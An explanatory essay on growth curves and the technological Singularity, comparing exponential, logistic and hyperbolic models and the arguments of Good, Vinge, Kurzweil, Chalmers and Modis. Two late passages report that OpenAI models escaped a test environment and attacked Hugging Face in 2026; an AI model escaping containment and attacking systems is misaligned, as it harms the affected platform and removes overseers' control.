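# Exponential Growth, S-Curves and the Technological Singularity

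## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Joi Ito suggested in *Resisting Reduction* (2017) that the same steeply rising curve excites people who believe in a coming technological Singularity and worries people who study systems. The Singularity is a supposed future point after which technological change outruns human prediction or control. Believers expect self-reinforcing progress to carry technology past any currently foreseeable limit. System dynamics is a discipline that explains how things grow, stabilize or oscillate by tracing their feedback loops. Its students see self-reinforcing growth and want to know what will stop it.

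Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, traces the idea of a technological singularity to the 1950s. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer than itself. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge coined the term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

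Both camps tend to call the curve "exponential", but the word has an exact meaning. Logistic growth, which levels off, and hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity on a particular date, can both look exponential on a graph.

### Stocks and feedback loops

The number of fish in a pond is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates over time. Births add to it and deaths subtract from it, so it can change only as fast as those two flows allow. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, compared a stock to the water in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. A stock needn't be physical, and her examples include trust in public officials. For the Singularity, the stock that matters is usually knowledge or computing power.

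In a reinforcing loop, which engineers call "positive feedback", the larger the stock, the faster it grows. For example, more fish lay more eggs, which become more fish. "Positive" doesn't mean good here. Penn State's course page *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* gives the example of soil erosion. Eroded soil supports fewer trees, and fewer trees hold less soil in place.

But the pond is small, and more fish use up more of its food and oxygen, so they breed less and die sooner. This is a balancing loop, or negative feedback, in which a change in the stock sets off effects that oppose the change. The Penn State course's pond model has four balancing loops, because food and oxygen each affect both births and deaths.

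The reinforcing and balancing loops all run at once, and the strongest one at any moment determines how the stock behaves. In *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter of her book *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows calls a change in which loop is strongest "shifting dominance". When a pond has few fish, for example, breeding dominates and the population grows rapidly, until the fish become crowded and hunger dominates instead.

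A reinforcing loop on its own nearly always produces exponential growth. In *Unexpected Behaviors in Higher-Order Positive Feedback Loops*, a paper for Forrester's teaching project at MIT, Aaron Ashford (1995) states the rule as "the more you've got, the faster you get it" and then looks for exceptions. He linked two, three and four stocks in a ring, each feeding the next, and found starting values from which the ring died away to zero or oscillated. In the rings of three and four stocks, a change of one thousandth in a single starting value was enough to restore exponential growth. Apart from the trivial case of an empty pond, which stays empty, all his exceptions start with at least one stock below zero. A population can't be negative, so these exceptions matter little here. A more important qualification is that a reinforcing loop can be stronger than exponential growth requires.

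### Three growth equations

In the equations below, x is the size of the stock, t is time, and dx/dt is the speed at which the stock is growing at a given moment. Exponential growth is the plain reinforcing loop:

dx/dt = rx

The constant r is the growth rate. Multiplying it by x creates the feedback loop, because doubling the stock doubles the speed at which it grows. The percentage rate is constant, so the doubling time is too. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by r. Penn State's *Growth, Delays, and Tipping Points* gives the usual shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage rate, so $1,000 at 6% interest becomes $2,000 in a little under twelve years. The shortcut is accurate only for small rates. Computer scientist Ed Felten notes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every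 18 months, amounts to growth of about 60% a year. At that rate, the shortcut would give a doubling time of 14 months instead of 18.

An exponential is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale because its doubling time is constant. Such a scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Each doubling therefore raises the line by the same height in the same time, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. This makes a logarithmic graph a good test of whether growth is exponential. If the line bends downwards, the percentage rate is falling, and if it bends upwards, the rate is rising.

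Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a balancing loop:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling at which the curve flattens, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. The bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. When x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When x reaches K, the bracket is 0 and growth stops. Theodore Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that, under this law, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains.

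Food and oxygen set K for the pond, but it is much less obvious what would set it for knowledge. Sandberg suggests one candidate, a finite number of useful facts about nature, which become harder to find as fewer remain.

A logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it reaches half the ceiling. Until then, each period adds more to the stock than the one before, and afterwards each adds less. The percentage growth rate, however, falls from the beginning and is down to half of r by the inflection point. A logistic curve is therefore never perfectly straight on a logarithmic scale, though early on the bend is too slight to see in real data.

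Hyperbolic growth strengthens the reinforcing loop instead of checking it:

dx/dt = kx²

The constant k scales the speed of growth, as r did, but doubling the stock now quadruples that speed. The equation can also be read as exponential growth whose percentage rate, kx, rises with the stock.

Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that shows how hyperbolic growth could happen. In the model, people live at subsistence level, so the population can increase only as technology improves. Technology improves at a speed proportional to the existing technology and to the number of people, since more people include more inventors. Together, these assumptions make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to the population itself, which is the x² equation. Kremer checked this against the historical record and found that growth rates had gone up roughly in proportion to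 population.

The solution of the hyperbolic equation has the form C/(T − t). As t approaches T, the divisor approaches zero and the stock goes to infinity, so T is the date of a finite-time singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and published it in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The curve fitted past centuries well, but Sandberg notes that the population has not followed it since about 1970.

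### The three curves in numbers

All three stocks start at 1. The exponential stock doubles every period, the logistic stock has the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic stock follows dx/dt = 0.1x².

| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic, 0.1x² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 10 |
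| 9.9 | 955 | 489 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | no value |

The logistic and exponential curves agree closely for the first half of the climb to the logistic curve's inflection point, then diverge within a few doublings. At time 5 the logistic stock is only 3% behind the exponential one, a gap that measurement error alone could easily hide. At time 7 the gap is 11%. The logistic stock passes its inflection point just before time 10, when it is about half the size of the exponential stock. By time 15 the exponential stock is 34 times larger.

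The hyperbolic stock looks the least remarkable of the three for nearly the whole run. At time 9 it stands at 10 against the exponential's 512, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a period before time 10. It surges so late because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The stock needs 5 periods to go from 1 to 2, 2.5 more to reach 4, 1.25 more to reach 8, and so on. The series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten periods. An exponential stock can never do this, since each of its doublings takes the same time.

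### Why an exponential has no knee

Exponential growth has no point at which it changes from slow to explosive, though people often speak as if it did. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line, which has no corner. Kurzweil's book says of exponential growth, in a well-known sentence, that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". A reader's blog post, *Singularity is near* (2005), quoted the sentence and objected that exponential curves have no knees. Modis makes the same objection.

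On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve seems to bend upwards two or three doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. That edge is usually the present day. If a graph shows the first ten periods of the doubling stock and is tall enough for 1,024, the stock is at 3% of the graph's height at time 5 and appears to turn upwards around time 7 or 8. If the graph runs to time 15 instead, with room for 32,768, the stock is at 3% of the height at time 10, and the apparent bend moves to time 12 or 13, even though the stock is growing exactly as before.

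Kevin Kelly bases his argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* on this point. He points out that anyone who drew the chart, in 1800 or at any other time, would see the near-vertical part at their own date, so the Singularity is a phantom that moves with the observer. This is decisive against anyone who reads a date off the steep end of an exponential, but it doesn't work against hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic stock in the table reaches infinity at time 10, and an observer who knew the equation would calculate that same date at time 2 or at time 9.

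Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared; when the internet later went from 10 million to 80 million by the same three doublings, it changed ordinary life. That seems right, but it means the corner lies in the effects of growth rather than in the curve. A forecaster then has to say what level of the stock would be transformative, and why, which can't be read off the curve. Mistakes about that level have a fairly small effect on the date, since getting it wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by fewer than seven doublings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also accepts that the curve looks the same everywhere. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*,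 describes progress as always looking vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

### What it takes to reach infinity

A mathematical singularity requires faster than exponential growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that if a stock x grows at a rate proportional to x^p, any power p above 1 is enough. With a constant of 1 and a starting stock of 1, x reaches infinity at time 1 when p = 2, at time 10 when p = 1.1, and at time 100 when p = 1.01. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and x never reaches infinity.

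This makes the difference hard to see while the growth is under way. By time 5 the exponential stock has grown 148-fold and the stock with p = 1.01 has grown 169-fold, yet only the second is heading for infinity on a fixed date. When p is below 1, a case people often forget, growth continues forever at an ever lower percentage rate, so a falling growth rate is not enough to show that a ceiling exists.

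Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't always lead to a singularity. Moravec's next example multiplies the exponential equation by a slowly rising factor, one plus the logarithm of x. The result is a double exponential, which reaches nearly 200 million at time 3, compared with 20 for the plain exponential, but remains finite at all times. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again.

Felten relies on this distinction when he argues that the Singularity can't be a literal singularity. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, which overstates the case. Commenting on the post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't keep rising indefinitely, but he thought the important question was whether growth could reach 10%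 or 100% a year before technology runs into its limits. Most people would call that a singularity, he argued, even if no formula reached infinity.

Some economists reject models with p above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this misunderstands what models are for. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth model that reaches infinity in year T may describe the years well before T accurately, and T is sensibly read as a sign that something the model leaves out will take over before then. World population, for example, followed a hyperbola for a long stretch of history before its growth rate fell.

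### What people mean by "the Singularity"

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and notes that even Vinge's founding essay uses several of them. Four of the nine matter most for an argument about growth curves.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg lists Kurzweil under this meaning. It doesn't require a break at any particular moment, and the lower part of an S-curve would qualify for as long as it lasts.

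Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves and so become better at improving themselves. The idea involves a reinforcing loop of unspecified strength. Growth is hyperbolic if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, but the loop fades if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough. Sandberg found many models of technological and economic growth, but a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

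Vinge also used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, beyond which people today can't foresee events because change is too fast or because minds greater than theirs are directing it. This is a claim about what forecasters can know, and it doesn't imply any particular growth curve. Kurzweil used the word in much the same way in his reply to Kelly, where he compared the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, and called infinity irrelevant.

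The finite-time singularity is the idea that progress will become infinite on some date. Sandberg doubts that more than a handful of people find it plausible. He complains that the name has nevertheless led critics to assume that everyone holds this view and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Showing that nothing grows to infinity does not refute the ideas of accelerating change, an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

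Two more of the ideas Sandberg collects don't fit the usual contrast between a Singularity and an S-curve. Some writers, including Modis, have used "Singularity" to mean the inflection point of one very large logistic curve, when the pace of change peaks and begins to slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, sketched a case that needs no acceleration, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level, attracts little notice, and then quickly crosses the narrow range between the least and most intelligent humans.

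The ambiguity still causes confusion. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts their remarks with those of Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed because the models had neither set their own goals nor shown that they could sustain themselves. Altman means a gradual transformation that begins while daily life still looks normal, whereas Jackson is asking whether machines have escaped human control. A growth curve of any shape could leave Jackson's question unanswered.

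## The case for runaway growth

The idea of an intelligence explosion began with the question of what it would take to build a thinking machine, rather than with a growth curve. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, took up this question in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could probably make one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling,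 but thought this unlikely.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's better-known paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

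The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

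Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a biological machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how the first AI comes about. Researchers can easily extend a machine learning system by improving the algorithm or training the system for longer, but a brain simulation is not easy to extend, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

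Good's reasoning supports the third premise, but only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machines level off at about 21% more intelligent than the first.

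Chalmers thinks the thesis may well fail somewhere, but the conclusion requires it to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The thesis also does not have to concern general intelligence, a notion that many people distrust. It can concern any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, as long as other abilities that people care about rise with it.

Chalmers needs a separate argument to show that the explosion would be fast, and he traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time they need for the next. In the sequence Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 1996, speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so the growth is hyperbolic.

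Sandberg works through Solomonoff's equations, which start at the point where machines can do research about as well as people. If spending on AI at first adds the equivalent of the entire human computer science community each year, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. If it adds only a hundredth as much, the model takes a little over 21 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. The result depends far more on the assumption that twice as many researchers, human or artificial, will make computers improve twice as fast.

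Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought that software was the main obstacle and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to predicting its arrival.

### Vinge's version

Vinge relied on those hardware trends. He had used the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, according to Chalmers, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had far more influence. It described four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the pair counts as one superhuman mind, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had been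 improving at a remarkably steady rate. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge explained the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way. Vinge saw no reason why those machines wouldn't create still more intelligent ones even faster.

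Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yet he doubted that governments could prevent the Singularity, however frightened they were. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought a ban would merely ensure that someone else made the advance first.

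Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Perhaps single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He thought people would remember this period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Computers kept improving through the 2000s, which removes one reason to expect no Singularity but is far from showing that one will occur.

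### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued from a trend that he believes has been running since life began, whereas Good and Vinge argued from what a machine could do once it existed. He describes two reinforcing loops. In one, people use the results of each stage of technology to create the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. In the other, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and effort, which raises its growth rate. Kurzweil therefore expects "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

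Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. He calls each approach to a problem a paradigm, which provides exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. In *One Half an Argument*, published in the online magazine Edge, he describes the history of computing as a cascade of S-curves. In another Edge piece, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could go no further, and then transistors took over. On this view, computing as a whole doesn't follow the logistic curve of its individual technologies, because a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens.

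Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep growing exponentially without it.

His main evidence is price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the line bent upwards. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. It had taken ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day.

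This is good evidence that computing survived several changes of technology, but it doesn't show that other technologies would, or that computing always will. Kurzweil's law also covers the rest of technology and biological evolution, where his evidence is much weaker. He relies on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and points out that the gaps between them have shrunk. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter, objects that his chart really shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. As Sandberg notes, people remember recent events in more detail and find them more dramatic. A list of milestones would therefore tend to bunch up near the present even if the pace of change were steady. Kurzweil replotted a list of turning points compiled by Modis, who rejects his conclusion altogether.

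From such milestones Kurzweil concluded that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives that total. If the rate instead rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 15,000 years.

Sandberg finds it puzzling that, in Kurzweil's equations, the resources society puts into computing grow at a steady exponential rate no matter how much people learn. If new knowledge increased those resources by making society richer, the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil had considered such faster growth in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, but he found it hard to justify in theory and tentatively ruled it out because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

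Kurzweil expects an AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. By 2045 he expects people to have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, which he calls the Singularity. These are his best-known dates, and he kept both in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. His record is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86% accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates are much lower.

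When critics object that no exponential lasts forever, Kurzweil replies that limits exist but lie beyond the Singularity. Chalmers likewise accepts that the laws of physics would stop any intelligence explosion, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near what physics allows. According to Sandberg, a system with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre can hold at most about 10^43 bits. Kurzweil puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 10^14. If each connection held one bit, the physical limit would be about 96 doublings above the brain's capacity. That answers anyone who thinks the Singularity is impossible because growth can't be infinite. It is a weaker answer to someone who expects growth to level off soon, because the cost of computers or the power to run them could become a limit long before physics does.

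### Abundance and long life

Believers are hopeful because they think research could cure most of what people suffer from, and machines would make research fast and cheap. Good expected major advances in medicine every month. He also expected unemployment, and overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease, but he hoped the machines would help solve both problems. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, but lists the end of the human race among the dangers.

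Kurzweil is much more confident. He expects that after the Singularity there will be no poverty, disease or want, and people will live as long as they wish. His optimism depends on humans merging with machines, because the growing intelligence would then belong to people instead of leaving them behind. He even hopes to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from DNA, memories and fifty boxes of belongings.

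Kurzweil argues that medical progress will reach a threshold beyond which people could live indefinitely. Each year that passes uses up a year of a person's remaining life, but medical progress gives some of it back. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he said that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year for each year lived and, after that, more than a year. In 2009, however, he had predicted that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen.

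Vinge thought even the best outcome would be strange. If people could live as long as they liked, their minds would have to keep growing or they would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But with that growth, they might eventually feel little sympathy for the people they had once been.

### World population as a hyperbola

Anyone who distrusts lists of milestones can look at a simpler record, the number of people alive. Von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, based the "Doomsday" curve of 1960 on estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

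N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. The three argued that people who can communicate act together against the hazards of nature, and that a larger population therefore grows faster.

The table compares their curve with rounded United Nations estimates, both in billions at mid-year. The last column gives the curve's annual growth rate at each date.

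| Year | Curve | Actual population | Growth rate of the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

For a generation after the forecast, the population was slightly ahead of the curve. But its growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas the curve's growth rate keeps rising. The population dropped below the curve only in the 1990s, so someone tracking the total would have noticed the change about two decades later than someone tracking the growth rate. According to United Nations projections, about 8.3 billion people will be alive on 13 November 2026.

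Kremer's 1993 model, in which more people make more inventions and better technology feeds more people, offers a reason why the curve had worked for so long. In the equations that Sandberg sets out, the level of technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = BLA

where L is the population and B is a constant. If the number of inventors made no difference, the L would disappear from the equation, and technology and population would both merely grow exponentially.

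Besides comparing growth rates with population over time, Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, and those inventions support more people, the larger regions should have become more densely populated. By about 1500 they had, with Eurasia and Africa the most densely populated, the Americas next and Australia far behind. This comparison is useful because a hyperbola fitted to one series of population estimates can't show why the population grew.

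The loop broke when birth rates fell across most of the world as incomes rose, so better technology no longer produced a proportionate increase in inventors. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg reviews, describes this as a shift from many children with short lives to fewer children in whom parents invest more. Each child can then contribute more to technology, so technology may continue to accelerate even though population doesn't.

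Believers in a Singularity think AI could restore the feedback loop between wealth and invention. If people could copy skilled minds as software, the number of inventors would no longer depend on the birth rate, and wealth could again pay for more inventors. Sandberg thinks extremely rapid growth would then be likely. Much depends on how hard new ideas are to find, since that affects the strength of the feedback in AI research.

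The economist Robin Hanson found that a short series of exponentials fitted estimates of world economic output over two million years better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate was roughly steady within each era, then jumped to more than a hundred times its previous level. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, and Hanson thought one might occur this century. His account supports the idea of a sudden break without continuous acceleration towards it, but it rests on only two earlier jumps.

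### Claims that the Singularity has begun

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers support it. In 2026 some of the industry's leaders suggested that the singularity was close or already under way. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and Musk and Altman later declared that it had arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up".

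In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that none of these men has defined the term, and he argues that the Singularity hasn't arrived under any of the usual definitions. He says technology is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off and the attack on Hugging Face began with a test that a human at OpenAI had launched without ordinary safeguards. He also says that people have not merged with computers. He doubts that the future has become impossible to foresee, and he finds it laughable to claim that Good's ultraintelligent machine has arrived. Marcus also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people.

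The complaint about definitions is fair. The Week had to supply a definition for Altman, a point at which people can no longer keep up with AI improving itself, and that is hard to reconcile with the smooth curve in Altman's 2025 essay. The rehiring is weaker evidence, because it shows only that present systems are less useful than some employers hoped. A reinforcing loop could already be running while the systems it produces are still unreliable. Chalmers noted that self-improvement could in principle start from a system well below human level, so the lack of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle whether the process leading to one has begun.

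The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a middle position. The Week quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But current systems don't keep learning as they work, and he compares them to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also says people might pass the point of no return without noticing, just as someone falling into a large black hole would feel nothing special at its edge.

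Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come one day, but most likely not this decade. He lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems can do no more than two. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, AI should be able to do the rest within about three years.

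## The case that growth levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts markets for a living, thinks the limits on computing are much closer than Kurzweil supposes. In his 2012 chapter, he argues that there will be no Singularity this century for three reasons: natural growth follows S-curves, several of the trends in Kurzweil's book were already slowing, and societies restrain trends that threaten to grow out of control.

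### How much growth remains

Modis applies the logistic equation beyond animal populations. A successful new product, for example, sells in proportion to the number of owners who can recommend it, until few possible buyers remain. He expects ideas, rumours, diseases and technologies to follow the same pattern, and concludes that anything now growing exponentially is on the early part of an S-curve.

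A short online essay, *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, also argues that exponential growth eventually levels off, because growth uses up resources. But it concedes that the growth still possible might make all growth so far look like a flat line. A limit that distant wouldn't undermine Kurzweil's argument, so Modis needs to show roughly where the limit is.

His method compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start. The logistic equation has this solution, where t₀ is the date of the inflection point and e is about 2.718:

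x = K / (1 + e^(r(t₀ − t)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the divisor is negligible, and x is almost equal to K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is a plain exponential. Dividing this matching exponential by x gives 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)). The exponential therefore exceeds the S-curve by a fraction d, where

d = e^(r(t − t₀))

Putting d back into the first equation gives the share of the ceiling that the process has reached:

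x/K = d/(1 + d)

The growth rate and the dates have dropped out, so the size of the gap alone determines how much growth remains.

| Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

Modis expects most readers to agree that nobody could overlook a gap of 15%. By then the process has reached 13% of its ceiling, which is 7.7 times the present level. He rounds this to 7. (His chapter describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his figures measure it against the present level, as the table does.)

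He then uses the result against Kurzweil's "knee". Since an exponential has no knee, he takes the word to mean the moment when a trend that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He argues that this can't happen much below 10% of the ceiling, because a process that young is as vulnerable as a seedling, or much above 13%, because by then the trend no longer looks exponential.

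Modis thinks three cases seem to confirm this. American oil production had reached about 7% of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. World population was at about 8% of its ceiling in 1850, and the number of transistors on a processor was at about 12.5% when he wrote. Growth from 7% to the ceiling is 14-fold, or fewer than four doublings, which he considers too little to be alarming.

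The algebra is correct, but it locates the ceiling only after someone has measured a gap. If data good enough to reveal a 5% gap showed none, the ceiling would be at least 21 times the present level, and could be a million times. Kurzweil's price-performance series was bending upwards on a logarithmic scale when Modis wrote, so it had no gap to measure. Modis obtains a maximum only by assuming that a trend starts to matter at about the time it starts to bend towards its ceiling.

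His three cases are weak support for that assumption. The transistor figure comes from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more doublings. For oil and population, later data had already shown a slowdown. Even in such cases, an exponential can be hard to tell from an S-curve. Both fitted the oil data equally well until 1951, when production was at about 20% of its ceiling.

Another of Modis's curves contradicts the lower limit of 10%. He fitted a logistic to world population over the past two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an error of up to 75%. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of 1% of that ceiling. (The chapter gives 23%, which doesn't match its other numbers.) If the curve were right, humanity would have transformed the planet before reaching even 1% of its ceiling.

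### S-curves inside larger S-curves

Modis argues in reply that Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. His two examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves.

In this scheme, the small S-curves last longest around the middle of the large one and become shorter towards both ends. Modis therefore uses product lifetimes to estimate how much of a technology's potential remains. If lifetimes have shrunk to 30% of their maximum, the technology is at 87% of its ceiling, according to his table. He suggests that a labourer loading boxes of computers could make this estimate by noticing that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before.

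He applied this method to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest before Microsoft replaced it. Vista lasted 57% as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its limit by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. By then Microsoft was adding features to Windows 10 through regular updates, so the interval between named versions no longer measured quite the same thing.

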